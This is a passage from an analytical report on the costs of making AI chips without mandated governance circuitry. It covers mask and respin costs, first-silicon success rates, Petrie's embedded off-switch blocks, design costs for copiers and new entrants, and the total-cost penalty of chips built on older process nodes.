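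Manufacturing takes most of the time. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* gives an average of 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, or roughly 40 days in the factory at 28nm and 60 days at 14nm. Making a 28nm mask took about another week. Those figures predate the widespread use of EUV. The projection for 7nm without EUV was 80 to 85 days, and an ASML manager expected EUV to save at least a month.

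Metal-only respins are faster because a foundry can hold back some wafers with their transistors already finished. At 1 to 1.5 days per layer, 11 wiring layers would take 11 to 17 days. Chang and colleagues said a metal-only respin takes several weeks.

The first wafers from revised masks are for testing. The designer has the chips packaged, runs real software on them, and checks them at different temperatures and voltages before committing to volume production. SemiAnalysis estimated that each revision takes a few months, including this work. If the test chips fail, the designer pays for another revision.

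### How often chips need another round

Siemens, which sells chip-design software, commissions a regular survey of verification engineers from Wilson Research Group. The survey measures how often a chip goes into production without a respin, which is called first-silicon success. The *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report*, published on Siemens' training site, Verification Academy, put the rate at 14 per cent in 2024, from a final sample of 597 participants. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, also from Siemens, put the 2026 rate at 5 per cent.

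Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* surveyed 604 people, of whom 320 worked on custom chips and 284 worked with FPGAs, chips that customers can reprogram after manufacture. Five per cent of the 320 is 16 people. Random sampling error alone would put the true rate between about 3 and 8 per cent, so the fall from 14 per cent is too large to be due to chance. But the participants included unusually many people working on processors and AI accelerators, which are hard to get right.

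Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable. Harry Foster, Siemens' chief verification scientist, told Semiconductor Engineering that the first-time success rate had historically been around 30 per cent and was 24 per cent in the survey before 2024 (*First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*). But Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says that the 2024 survey recruited people through a commercial sample provider instead of industry lists, and that some questions that year had high non-response. Siemens' accounts conflict, because the 2024 report describes a random sample from industry lists. Some of the apparent fall from 24 to 14 per cent may come from surveying different people.

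The survey respondents were describing whole projects, most of which presumably contained a lot of new logic, so their answers don't measure the risk of a small change to a chip that already works. Lee and Shin pointed out that errors tend to occur in new blocks, because designers have usually verified the reused ones already. A designer that deletes one block and keeps everything else should do far better than 5 per cent, although the survey doesn't show how much better.

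If each attempt has an independent probability p of working, the designer should expect to make 1/p attempts. That is 1.25 attempts at 80 per cent and two at 50 per cent. The difference could easily add several months to the schedule.

The surveys do show that respins are normal in chipmaking. Frank Schirrmeister of the design-software company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. Those companies already have the staff, contracts and budget for the kind of revision needed to leave out the governance circuitry.

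Checking the change may also be getting cheaper. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* found that 82.8 per cent of its 2026 participants reported using AI for verification beyond pilot projects, though only 9 per cent called it broadly integrated. Rerunning existing tests after a small change seems well suited to automation, but faster checking would do little to shorten the weeks a wafer spends in the factory.

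### When delay costs more than masks

Intel's server processors show how far a series of revisions can delay a product. Ice Lake first powered on in December 2018, needed six revisions, and launched in April 2021. Sapphire Rapids, its successor, first powered on in June 2020. By mid-2022 it had gone through 12 versions, and Intel still hadn't approved it for volume shipment, according to SemiAnalysis.

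Intel originally aimed to ship Sapphire Rapids in 2021. In June of that year, it moved production to early 2022 to allow "additional validation time" (CRN's *Intel Delays Sapphire Rapids Xeon CPU Production To Q1 2022* (2021)). The security bug then required another version and another postponement. The processor launched in January 2023, nearly two years later than once expected, as the *NY Times* reported.

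The masks were a minor part of the damage. Even if all 12 versions had needed a full set at Jones's 7nm price of $10.5 million, the masks would have cost $126 million over more than two years. The actual figure was probably lower, since many revisions reuse some masks. SemiAnalysis judged that the cost of revising masks wasn't a big issue for Intel, given its huge volumes, but that the delays badly hurt its competitiveness. By comparison, Intel expected the much shorter interruption to its 2011 chipset to reduce revenue by about $300 million in one quarter. It also set aside $700 million for repairs and replacements, which wouldn't be needed for a planned omission.

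Nvidia's Blackwell processor is more like the chips a mandate would cover. In August 2024 the company said it had changed the Blackwell mask to improve production yield, the share of chips that work (Fortune (2024)). Chief executive Jensen Huang said no functional changes were necessary, according to Quartz, and Nvidia still expected several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue in the fourth quarter. Earlier reports had described a delay of three months or more (CRN's *Nvidia*). If "several billion" means $3 billion, a one-quarter delay would postpone revenue equal to the cost of 100 mask sets at $30 million each.

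These examples exaggerate the cost of delay for a designer that is only removing governance circuitry. Sapphire Rapids was a complex new product that joined four chips in one package, and Intel was fixing many faults. A designer with a governed chip already on the market can keep selling it while engineers prepare the variant. It loses only the extra sales the variant would have brought in and the other work those engineers would have done. Delay is more expensive if the customers who want the variant won't accept the governed chip, because they may buy from a competitor in the meantime. Delay also leaves less time to sell the variant before a newer generation makes it less attractive.

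### Spreading the circuitry through the chip

All of this assumes that the governance circuitry is fairly self-contained. A mandate could require designers to spread it throughout the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each AI processor. Each block starts with a usage allowance of zero. It generates a random number and permits a limited amount of work once it receives a licence signed for that number. Each block also performs an essential operation, such as adding numbers or directing data, that works only with a valid licence.

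The blocks would take up very little of the chip. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows up to 40,000 transistors for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent. If their transistors are packed as densely as those on the rest of the chip, the blocks would take up about the same share of its area, or 4mm².

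This design is mainly a defence against people who already have finished chips. It aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more processors, with a secret billion-dollar private project as the main adversary and a hostile state as the more ambitious one. To use 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, an owner would have to work chip by chip, disabling most of the 100 million blocks without damaging the logic around them.

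The number of blocks matters much less to the designer. All the copies come from one description in the source files, or from a handful if the designer mixes several types, as Petrie recommends. Changing a description changes every copy made from it, on every chip the designer makes afterwards. Petrie treats tampering during design or manufacture as a separate threat, which he would counter by auditing the layout and examining sample chips.

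Deep integration would still raise the designer's costs of leaving the circuitry out. The largest increase comes from making it impossible to disable the circuitry through firmware. Petrie would build the authoriser's public keys into the circuit, partly to prevent deliberate misconfiguration after manufacture. If someone other than the designer holds the matching private keys, the designer can't switch the licensing off with an update and has to order new masks.

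A version of the chip without the governance blocks would probably need a full set of new masks. The blocks are all over the chip and perform operations it needs, so the designer would have to replace them with ordinary logic in thousands of places, redo much of the physical design and recheck the timing throughout. Petrie acknowledges that adding the blocks could complicate physical design, and removing them probably would too. A designer that wanted both versions from the start could make the blocks optional in its source files, as designers often do with other features. This would avoid most of the redesign, but the second version would still need its own layout, mask set and round of testing.

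Suppose all this costs $60 million at 5nm, with $30 million for masks and an assumed $30 million for engineering, test wafers and packaging. Spread over 100,000 chips, the total is $600 each, or 2 per cent of a $30,000 price. Over 10,000 chips, it is $6,000 each, or 20 per cent. Deep integration could therefore deter a designer from making a small batch without the circuitry for one customer, but it is unlikely to deter a designer that expects to sell many.

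### Why a designer would bother

Saving silicon isn't a plausible motive for leaving the circuitry out. If the entire $30,000 price of an H100 were proportional to the chip's area, removing 0.5 per cent of the area would save $150. The real saving would be much smaller, because the price also covers memory, packaging and profit. Even if it saved $150 a chip, a designer would have to sell 200,000 chips to recover the cost of a $30 million mask set.

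Possible problems for customers are a better reason to leave the circuitry out. A flaw in the security blocks could stop a legitimate customer's chips from working. The blocks on each chip would also send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers to request licences, and Petrie expects this to worry some operators of data centres isolated from outside networks for security. These problems give a designer reason to oppose a mandate, or to leave the circuits out where no law requires them, but less reason to break an existing law.

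The strongest motive for leaving the circuitry out is demand from buyers who expect a regulator to refuse them a licence, or who fear that a foreign government could later withdraw it. If omission costs F in total and the designer sells N chips without the circuitry, it pays when each sale brings in more than F / N in additional profit. In the example of 100,000 chips, that threshold is $600, and a buyer with no other source of advanced processors might pay far more.

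Some designers could lose customers by leaving the circuitry out. Export controls already prevent American companies from selling certain processors to certain customers, and Petrie suggested that governments might allow those sales if the chips carried a licensing mechanism.

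## What it costs a copier or a new entrant to make such a chip

A copier or a new entrant has to pay much of the non-recurring engineering cost (NRE) that the original designer has already covered. Feng and Ma (2022), in *Chiplet Actuary*, a cost model for products that combine several small chips, wrote that researchers rarely put numbers on NRE because it depends on the circumstances of each design team. Khazraee and colleagues did put numbers on it, and their model comes down to seven items:

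NRE = front-end labour + back-end labour + design tools + licensed blocks + masks + package design + system work

Front-end engineers write the chip's logic and test it in simulation. Back-end engineers do the physical design. System work covers the circuit board, the firmware and the software that sends jobs to the chip.

### A worked example

Khazraee and colleagues applied the model to a deep-learning accelerator based on DaDianNao, a published academic design. They estimated its NRE at $3.26 million at 40nm, $4.30 million at 28nm and $8.62 million at 16nm. The accelerator couldn't run fast enough on older nodes. The approximate breakdown below uses their salaries, fees and gate counts, and its totals are within about 2 per cent of theirs.

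| Item | 40nm | 28nm | 16nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end labour | $0.47m | $0.47m | $0.47m |
| Back-end labour | $0.20m | $0.20m | $0.40m |
| Design tools | $0.41m | $0.41m | $0.72m |
| Licensed blocks | $0.65m | $0.77m | $1.05m |
| Masks | $1.25m | $2.25m | $5.70m |
| Package design | $0.11m | $0.11m | $0.11m |
| System work | $0.18m | $0.18m | $0.18m |

Front-end labour is 30 person-months at a San Diego salary of $115,000 a year, plus 65 per cent for benefits and supplies. Back-end labour costs about 13 cents for each different logic gate that engineers have to place at 28nm, and 26 cents at 16nm, where multiple patterning makes the layout harder. The software for back-end work costs $20,000 a month, which is more than it costs to employ the engineer using it.

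Masks account for 38 per cent of the total cost at 40nm, 52 per cent at 28nm and 66 per cent at 16nm. The other costs are about $2 million at both 40nm and 28nm, so moving from 28nm to 40nm saves $1 million on masks and almost nothing else.

### Why the masks' share varies so much

In the same study, masks make up about 3 per cent of the NRE for a video-processing chip at 250nm and 88 per cent for a Bitcoin-mining chip at 16nm. Much of the difference comes from the node, because a 16nm mask set costs almost 90 times as much as a 250nm one, while front-end labour costs the same at both.

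The masks' share of the NRE also depends on the design. At 28nm, where all the chips need the same $2.25 million mask set, masks are 82 per cent of the NRE for the Bitcoin chip and 45 per cent for the video chip. The Bitcoin chip consists mostly of 769 copies of one 323,000-gate unit, which engineers design only once, and it needs hardly any licensed blocks. The video chip's basic unit has 3.56 million gates, and the chip also needs memory interfaces and a video decoder that costs $200,000 to license.

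Masks dominate the cost of simple, repetitive chips at newer nodes. The argument that chipmakers could leave out governance circuitry relies on cheap masks at mature nodes, but there the mask price is the least reliable guide to total cost, especially for a complicated chip.

### What commercial teams spend

Estimates for commercial AI chips are much higher. In *Chiplet Cloud*, Peng, Davidson and colleagues (2023) used the model from Khazraee and colleagues to estimate an NRE of $35 million for a 7nm chip that runs large language models. SemiAnalysis said in 2022 that several start-ups it had worked with each spent $50 million to $75 million on software, design and tape-out for 7nm chips. Jin, Lyu and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Mozart* that 5nm designs now often cost more than $100 million.

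The highest figure is for OpenAI's first chip, which the company designed with Broadcom for TSMC's 3nm process. Industry experts told Reuters in early 2025 that one version of such a processor could cost up to $500 million, and that the software and hardware around it could double that, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape*. This was an outside estimate, and OpenAI may have spent much less. Its team of 40 engineers would cost $20 million a year at an assumed $500,000 each, so most of the $500 million would have to go to Broadcom's work, licensed blocks, tools, masks and test wafers.

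The lowest recent figure is from Taalas, a Toronto start-up. Bajic said in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that Taalas had spent $30 million on its first product with a team of 24. The chip is about the same size as an H100, at 815mm², and has 53 billion transistors at TSMC's 6nm node, according to heise's *AI inference cast in silicon*. But Taalas built one AI model, Llama 3.1 8B, into the circuits, so the chip can run adapted versions of that model but not a different one, and heise called it a technology demonstrator. Taalas also avoided stacked memory, advanced packaging and high-speed connections, which are some of the most difficult parts of an ordinary AI processor.

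Taalas also had an experienced team. Its chief executive, Bajic, had founded the AI chip company Tenstorrent, where all three Taalas founders had worked, according to The Next Platform (2026). Many of the team had worked together for over 20 years. A less experienced team would probably have spent more.

The table compares these totals with the mask prices given earlier. It uses Jones's 7nm price for the 6nm chip as well.

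| Chip | Node | NRE | Mask set | Masks' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-learning accelerator (Khazraee and colleagues) | 28nm | $4.3m | $2.25m | 52% |
| Language-model chip (Peng and colleagues) | 7nm | $35m | $10.5m | 30% |
| Start-up chips (SemiAnalysis) | 7nm | $50m–75m | $10.5m | 14–21% |
| Taalas's first chip (Bajic) | 6nm | $30m | $10.5m | 35% |
| Costly 5nm designs (Jin and colleagues) | 5nm | over $100m | $30m | under 30% |
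| OpenAI's chip, high estimate (Reuters) | 3nm | $500m | $20m–40m | 4–8% |

### What the low estimates leave out

The most important omission is software. Khazraee and colleagues budgeted six person-months, or about $95,000, for cloud software. That might be enough for a company running one fixed program on its own servers. But customers who buy a general AI processor expect to run models written for other hardware, so they need a compiler to translate each model into the chip's instructions and drivers to let the rest of the computer control the chip.

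Google's first TPU, an AI chip made at 28nm, had two layers of software, according to *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing* by Xie, Davidson and colleagues. One layer handled only memory access and interrupts, and Google designed it to stay the same for years. The other had to accept programs written for ordinary processors and graphics chips, compile them and rearrange their data, and Google changed it often.

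Software also remains a cost after launch. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says that each new family of models still needs new kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's main calculations. With AI's help, OpenAI needed less than two months to get high performance from three open-weight models (which anyone can download) that it hadn't planned to run on the chip. A company can keep this work small if it runs only its own models, but not if it wants to sell chips to everyone.

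Networking is also largely missing from the academic accelerator, which works in groups of 64 units inside one server. Large AI models run across many servers, and the chips have to exchange data quickly enough that they don't spend much time waiting. OpenAI treated the network as part of its chip's architecture. Broadcom handled the networking and the silicon implementation, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*.

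SemiAnalysis found that verification and validation were the largest single cost for a new chip team, and warned that a long delay could put a start-up out of business. Khazraee and colleagues budgeted for one mask set, which assumes that the first version works. A second set at 28nm would raise their total from $4.3 million to about $6.6 million. TechNode (2025), summarising Reuters, reported that a tape-out usually costs tens of millions of dollars. The chip arrives roughly half a year later and may not work.

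These omissions don't make the academic figures wrong, because Khazraee and colleagues were pricing a narrow accelerator for a company that already had the servers, the customers and the program to run. But someone replacing a governed AI processor would need a more capable chip and much more software.

### Stolen files, rebuilt designs and fresh starts

How much of this a copier pays depends on what it has. Feng and Ma's model helps here, because it separates work on individual blocks from work on the whole chip:

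NRE = K<sub>c</sub>S<sub>c</sub> + ΣK<sub>m</sub>S<sub>m</sub> + C

S<sub>c</sub> is the area of the chip and S<sub>m</sub> is the area of each block. K<sub>m</sub> is the cost per unit area of designing and testing a block, and K<sub>c</sub> is the cost per unit area of physical design and of verifying the complete system. C covers fixed costs such as masks and licences. Feng and Ma point out that reusing existing blocks removes only the middle term, the cost of designing and testing blocks. They add that system verification and physical design have to be repeated and are a large part of the total.

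A copier with stolen source files is in roughly that position. In the 28nm example, it would avoid up to $0.47 million of front-end labour, and another $0.77 million if it also had usable copies of the licensed blocks and ignored the licences. If it had the finished layout too, it could skip most of the back-end work. It would then pay for little besides masks, package design and system work, which total about $2.5 million, nearly all of it for masks.

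This is the best case for the omission argument, but it has strict conditions. The stolen layout still contains the governance circuitry, so the copier has to make and test the same changes as the original designer would, without the engineers who know the chip. A copier that took the files for a 5nm processor to a 28nm foundry would also have to redo the physical design, replace the blocks tied to the 5nm process and cut the design down to fit, because 28nm transistors are much larger. A copier can have both cheap masks and a finished layout only if the stolen chip was designed for 28nm.

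A copier without the files could try to reconstruct the design from finished chips. None of these cost models includes the cost of doing that. The copier wouldn't have to invent an architecture, but an H100 has 80 billion transistors, and a map of them doesn't show what each part is for. Without a test suite or the designers' notes, the copier would need to understand the chip well enough to remove the governance circuitry without breaking anything. Spreading governance blocks through the chip is only a moderate nuisance to the designer, but it would be a much greater obstacle to this copier. For a large processor, reconstruction could easily cost more than a new design.

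Both kinds of copier have one real advantage over a new entrant. A close enough copy can run the software already written for the original, and the low estimates mostly leave out the cost of software. The advantage shrinks as the copy departs from the original or as the original's maker updates its software.

A new entrant pays the full cost of making the chip, but it has no governance circuitry to remove. It can also choose a process node it has access to and design for the few models it wants to run. Taalas took this approach furthest.

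### The first Bitcoin chips

Small teams have built custom chips at older nodes, most famously for Bitcoin mining. Miners compete to find a number that gives a certain kind of result when put through a formula, and the winner earns new bitcoins. In 2012 they used graphics processors and reprogrammable chips. Within about a year, three small companies had released custom mining chips, as Xie and colleagues recount.

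| Company | Node | Money | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASICMiner | 130nm | about $160,000 from selling shares online | started July 2012; mining by 14 February 2013 |
| Avalon | 110nm | advance sales of 300 machines at $1,299 each | first machine reached a customer on 30 January 2013 |
| Butterfly Labs | 65nm | over $250,000 in orders on the first day; masks about $500,000 | orders from June 2012; target November 2012; backlog cleared around November 2013 |

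ASICMiner had three founders, who raised money on internet forums and answered hundreds of questions from potential investors. Their budget was far below the NRE that Khazraee and colleagues' model gives for a Bitcoin chip at 130nm, which is $790,000, including $290,000 for masks. The founders must have paid much less for masks or had money besides the share sale, and they presumably didn't pay themselves San Diego salaries. The academic estimates can therefore be too high for a simple enough chip.

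The precedent has limits even for simple chips, because Xie and colleagues describe the companies that reached the market first and leave out any team that ran out of money beforehand. Butterfly Labs, the most established of the three, missed its target by months. Its chip used four to eight times as much power as expected, and the company had to redesign all its machines. One model shipped with two chips instead of the one it should have needed.

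An AI accelerator is much harder to build than a Bitcoin chip. A Bitcoin chip repeatedly adds one to a number, runs a fixed calculation twice and checks the answer. Each attempt is independent, so the chip needs no outside memory and almost no communication with other chips. It also needs very little software. The designers had a head start, because open-source versions for reprogrammable chips had been available since June 2011. An AI accelerator has to move huge amounts of data between its memory, its arithmetic units and other chips, and its owner will want it to run models that didn't exist when engineers designed it.

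The Bitcoin teams also had far more room for error. ASICMiner's 130nm chip was 40 times more energy-efficient than a 28nm graphics processor, so even a rough first design could sell. A new AI chip has to compete with processors that already specialise in AI calculations. OpenAI reported that its chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times more work per watt, at peak throughput, than the systems it tested against. A power mistake like Butterfly Labs' would have wiped out that advantage.

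### AI tools and open designs

Design labour is getting cheaper, and this is the strongest reason to expect the second premise to become more accurate. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, March 2026) describes an AI agent that turned a 219-word specification into a layout for a complete processor in 12 hours, without human help. The processor's performance was about that of a cheap Intel laptop processor from 2011. The layout measured 0.07mm on each side, so about 166,000 of them would cover the area of an H100. *CHIA* (2026), a framework for research on AI-driven chip design, cites a follow-up to *Design Conductor* whose title says that an agent took 80 hours to build an accelerator for running AI models.

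People still direct some of this work. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote, tested and improved a small processor, while a human set the goals, suggested directions and approved the results. The tests used a reprogrammable chip, which avoided the cost of masks but also left out the difficulties of manufacturing.

OpenAI's chip is the best evidence from a full-size commercial project. The company said AI helped it get from initial design to tape-out in nine months, by exploring implementations and speeding up verification. HotHardware gives two to three years as the usual time for a high-performance chip at a leading-edge node. SemiAnalysis counted about 16 months from the first hiring. That figure is more relevant to a new entrant, which would also have to hire a team, and it is still very fast. It is hard to tell how much of the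 gain came from AI and how much from Broadcom's experience.

Better tools are also becoming easier to buy. Downing (2026) reported in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* that Synopsys, a design-software company, planned to make seven design agents generally available by the end of 2026. But chip design still took considerable time and labour, Hess (2026) wrote that August in *Agentrys, agentic chip design startup backed by MediaTek, raises US$24.5M in funding*.

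How much the tools save depends on the project's budget. In the 28nm example, front-end and back-end labour is only 15 per cent of the NRE, so eliminating all of it would save less than $0.7 million. A commercial budget has more to cut. If a 7nm chip costs $60 million, including $10.5 million for masks, and AI halves everything else, the total falls to about $35 million and the masks' share rises from 18 to 30 per cent. As design gets cheaper, the cost of a new chip approaches the cost of its masks, licensed blocks and test wafers.

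Xie and colleagues suggested RISC-V, a free standard for processor instructions with many open designs, as one way to cut licence fees. But other blocks cost more than small control processors. In Khazraee and colleagues' price list for 28nm, the circuits that send signals over a fast PCI-E connection cost $510,000, and those for external memory cost $390,000. Such circuits are partly analogue, and engineers have to tune them to one manufacturing process, which makes them harder to share freely.

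*RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese industry analysis from 虎嗅网, reports that AI tools are cutting design cycles from 18–24 months to less than a year. But it identifies data and proven blocks as the main barriers, because most real designs stay inside chip companies. AI therefore helps established designers and well-connected entrants more than it helps outsiders, at least for now.

### Who could make a variant for little more than the masks

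The second premise, that an ungoverned variant costs little more than its masks, is nearly true for the original designer and for a copier that has the complete design files, including the layout, and access to the same process at a willing foundry. Theft of those files would undermine a mandate more than any fall in mask prices, so the mandate depends partly on keeping design files secure.

The premise is false for a copier that has to move a stolen design to another node, and probably further off for one that has to reconstruct the design. For a new entrant, it is off by a factor of about three for Taalas's narrow chip and five to seven for the start-ups SemiAnalysis described. The factor is at least 12 if the high estimate for OpenAI's chip is right, not counting the extra software and hardware. Simple Bitcoin chips come closest to an exception, but they can't do an AI processor's job.

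Even if the premise is false, the variant may still be affordable. An NRE cost of $75 million adds $750 to each of 100,000 chips, or 2.5 per cent of a $30,000 price. Even $500 million adds only $5,000 per chip. A government or a large AI company could pay either sum. A buyer that wants only 10,000 chips would pay an extra $7,500 or $50,000 for each one, which is a strong reason to accept the governed version. Design costs therefore protect a mandate well against small and medium-sized evaders, but mainly delay large ones. Developing a chip took OpenAI about 16 months and takes most teams at the leading edge two to three years.

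## What an older-node chip without the circuitry is worth

A buyer who can afford an ungoverned variant may not want one, because on an older node each unit of work takes more silicon and electricity. The buyer therefore has to compare total cost of ownership (TCO), the cost of buying, housing and powering hardware over its working life.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a buyer needs a quantity of computing Q. The variant costs F in NRE, plus a TCO of t<sub>v</sub> for each unit of computing. The governed chip has a TCO of t<sub>g</sub> per unit, and the buyer would pay up to V to avoid outside control. The buyer prefers the variant when

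F + Qt<sub>v</sub> < Qt<sub>g</sub> + V.

The governed chip's NRE isn't a separate term because its seller recovers it through the price. Rearranged, the rule is that V must exceed F + Q(t<sub>v</sub> − t<sub>g</sub>).

For a variant at the same node as the governed chip, the two TCO figures are nearly equal, so V only has to cover F. At an older node, t<sub>v</sub> is usually higher, and the penalty grows with the size of the fleet. A large order spreads the cost of the masks over more chips, but every extra chip adds to the electricity bill.

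### An example at 28nm and 16nm

Khazraee and colleagues calculated both the total cost of ownership (TCO) and the non-recurring engineering (NRE) cost of their deep-learning accelerator. Their TCO covers servers, electricity, power delivery, land and interest. They measured computing in trillions of operations per second (TOps/s).

| | 40nm | 28nm | 16nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRE | $3.259m | $4.301m | $8.616m |
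| Computing per server | 118 TOps/s | 470 TOps/s | 1,176 TOps/s |
| Power per server | 2,312 W | 3,493 W | 3,184 W |
| Server cost per TOps/s | $20.25 | $13.25 | $6.30 |
| TCO per TOps/s | $100.40 | $44.28 | $17.78 |

At 28nm, buying the servers accounts for only 30 per cent of the TCO. The rest is the cost of housing and running them.

For a buyer that commissions its own chip, a 16nm version costs $4.315 million more to develop than a 28nm version but $26.50 less per TOps/s to own. The two break even at about 163,000 TOps/s ($4.315 million divided by $26.50), or roughly 350 of the 28nm servers. At that size the buyer spends about $11.5 million at either node. The table shows total spending, including NRE, for smaller and larger fleets.

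| Fleet | 40nm | 28nm | 16nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 TOps/s | $4.3m | $4.7m | $8.8m |
| 100,000 TOps/s | $13.3m | $8.7m | $10.4m |
| 1 million TOps/s | $104m | $49m | $26m |
| 10 million TOps/s | $1,007m | $447m | $186m |

So 28nm costs a small buyer about half as much as 16nm, but a large buyer more than twice as much. The break-even fleet, at 163,000 TOps/s, is tiny by current standards. *Defying Moore*, a Communications of the ACM article about specialised chips at 12nm, lists Nvidia's H100 at 756 TOps/s for 16-bit arithmetic. If the two sources count operations the same way, the break-even fleet equals the peak output of only about 215 H100s.

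The prices date from late 2016, and the calculation assumes that the first version of the chip works. The break-even point rises in proportion to the gap in NRE. If the newer chip cost $40 million more to develop and the TCO figures stayed the same, break-even would come at 1.5 million TOps/s, or about 2,000 H100s, which is still a small fleet for a leading AI company.

A buyer unsure how far its fleet will grow could start at the older node and move later. Porting the accelerator to the next node raised its TCO by only 6 per cent compared with redesigning it for that node. However, the buyer would have to pay for a second mask set.

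The example favors the older node too much because it compares two chips that the buyer commissions itself, so choosing 28nm saves $4.315 million of NRE. A buyer of a governed chip already on sale never pays that NRE as a lump sum. If the governed chip were the 16nm one, at $17.78 per TOps/s, the 28nm variant would cost more at every fleet size. For 163,000 TOps/s, the governed chips would cost $2.9 million and the variant $11.5 million, so avoiding control would have to be worth at least $8.6 million to the buyer. For very large fleets, it would have to be worth about one and a half times the cost of the governed chips.

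Khazraee and colleagues nevertheless recommended older nodes for many data-centre chips, because the alternative was much worse. For deep learning, it was an Nvidia K20X graphics processor with a TCO of $17,580 per TOps/s, almost 400 times that of the 28nm accelerator. Their rule of thumb was that a custom chip at least breaks even if the existing computation costs more than twice the NRE and the chip at least halves the cost per operation. In 2016, a 28nm chip easily met the second condition, so the main obstacle was finding a workload large enough to justify the NRE. A 28nm chip competing with a current AI processor would have great difficulty halving the cost per operation.

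### Estimates of the gap, from 3 to 33

The best-known estimates of how much worse older nodes are differ by more than a factor of ten. The high one comes from Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), they argued that older AI chips use so much energy that their overall costs are at least ten times higher. They concluded that it was "virtually impossible" to develop and deploy leading AI systems without state-of-the-art chips.

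They estimate a factor of about 33 between leading-node and trailing-node chips. A 2026 paper cites this figure, and Antoine Buteau's blog post about that paper, *Compute Is Not a Commodity*, warns that the figure depends on the reference design, utilisation, electricity price and data-centre overhead.

*The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020), an article from the Chinese technology site 雷锋网, describes the model, which starts with an imaginary chip resembling Nvidia's 16nm P100. At 5nm, the chip measures 610mm² and has 90.7 billion transistors. For older nodes, the model keeps the specification the same but lowers the transistor density, so the same circuit needs more silicon. Each 5nm chip costs $426, made up of $238 for manufacturing, $108 for design, and $80 for packaging and testing.

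Manufacturing costs alone give little reason to prefer the newest node. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000* gives modeled prices of $16,988 for a 5nm wafer and $9,346 for a 7nm wafer. But the modeled chip takes up less of the 5nm wafer, so it costs almost the same to make at either node, $238 at 5nm and $233 at 7nm. The main advantage of the newer node is therefore the electricity it saves after purchase.

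The factor of 33 probably compares the leading edge with nodes far older than 28nm. The model covers nodes back to 90nm, and CSET's shorter brief, *Why AI Chips Matter*, gives a factor of at least ten over three years for chips at 16nm and below against older ones. Energy figures from other sources support this reading. According to Khazraee and colleagues, energy per operation fell by a factor of 8.8 between 90nm and 16nm. The scaling table in *Defying Moore* gives another factor of three between 16nm and 5nm, so the total from 90nm to 5nm is about 26. Between 28nm and 5nm, the same two sources imply a factor of only 6.6.

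The ratio also depends on whether the buyer pays the cost of production or the market price. Electricity matters a lot relative to a production cost of $426, but much less relative to the $30,000 price of an H100. An H100 drawing 350 watts for three years uses about 9,200 kilowatt-hours, which costs $740 at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if a 28nm chip needed 6.6 times as much energy for the same work, the bill would rise by only about $4,100.

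High market prices therefore help a maker that can produce its own chips at cost. At the rates in the worked example, 756 TOps/s at 28nm has a TCO of about $33,500, not much more than the price of one H100. This is the best financial case for an older-node chip, but the servers would draw 5.6 kilowatts to match the peak arithmetic of a single 350-watt H100. The accelerator also has no external memory, so a large model would have to be split across many chips.

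### The case for a much smaller gap

*Defying Moore* puts the benefit of moving from 12nm to 3nm at no more than 2.9 times for typical AI work. Its argument is that transistors have improved much faster than memory. The model divides a program's running time into three shares: r<sub>b</sub> for operations limited by memory bandwidth, r<sub>c</sub> for those limited by arithmetic, and r<sub>l</sub> for those limited by latency, or the wait for each small step to finish. If the newer node speeds these up by s<sub>b</sub>, s<sub>c</sub> and s<sub>l</sub>, then

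speedup = 1 / (r<sub>b</sub>/s<sub>b</sub> + r<sub>c</sub>/s<sub>c</sub> + r<sub>l</sub>/s<sub>l</sub>).

For a language model, the article assumes that bandwidth, arithmetic and latency take up 26, 64 and 10 per cent of the time. Designers can attach the same memory to either chip, so s<sub>b</sub> is 1. A 3nm chip of the same size has room for 6.7 times as much arithmetic circuitry, running 2.165 times as fast, so s<sub>c</sub> is 14.5. Extra area helps less with latency, and taking the square root of 6.7 makes s<sub>l</sub> about 2.6. The speedup is then

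1 / (0.26 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9.

The 3nm chip spends most of its remaining runtime waiting for memory, so even infinitely fast arithmetic would raise the speedup only to about 3.3x.

The gap could be larger than 2.9, though, because it depends on the shares. With the shares the article reports from measurements of Nvidia's V100, a 12nm chip, the same formula gives a gap of 3.2 for the language model BERT and 4.5 for a speech-recognition model. However, the article's model usually predicted too large a gain in a test on the improvement from the V100 to the 7nm A100. For BERT, it predicted 2.3 times, and the measured figure was 2.1. A plausible range for the gap between 12nm and 3nm is two to five, still far below 33.

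The gap of 2.9 depends most on the assumption that both chips have equal memory bandwidth. If the 3nm chip had five times the bandwidth of the 12nm chip, the gap would be 7.4. An older-node chip therefore needs modern stacked memory to do well, and its maker may not be able to get any.

The model also considers only training on a single machine. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and with slower chips, more of them must be connected. The article treats this as a separate problem and cites a finding that perfect communication would improve performance by 10 to 40 per cent. That seems a reasonable way to isolate the effect of transistors, but it leaves out the extra communication that a large fleet of older-node chips would need.

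According to the article, a 3nm wafer costs 2.62 times as much as a 12nm one, so a 3nm chip that is 2.9 times as fast does only about 11 per cent more work per dollar of silicon. But to do the same work, the owner of the 12nm chips would need nearly three times as many packages, memory stacks and servers.

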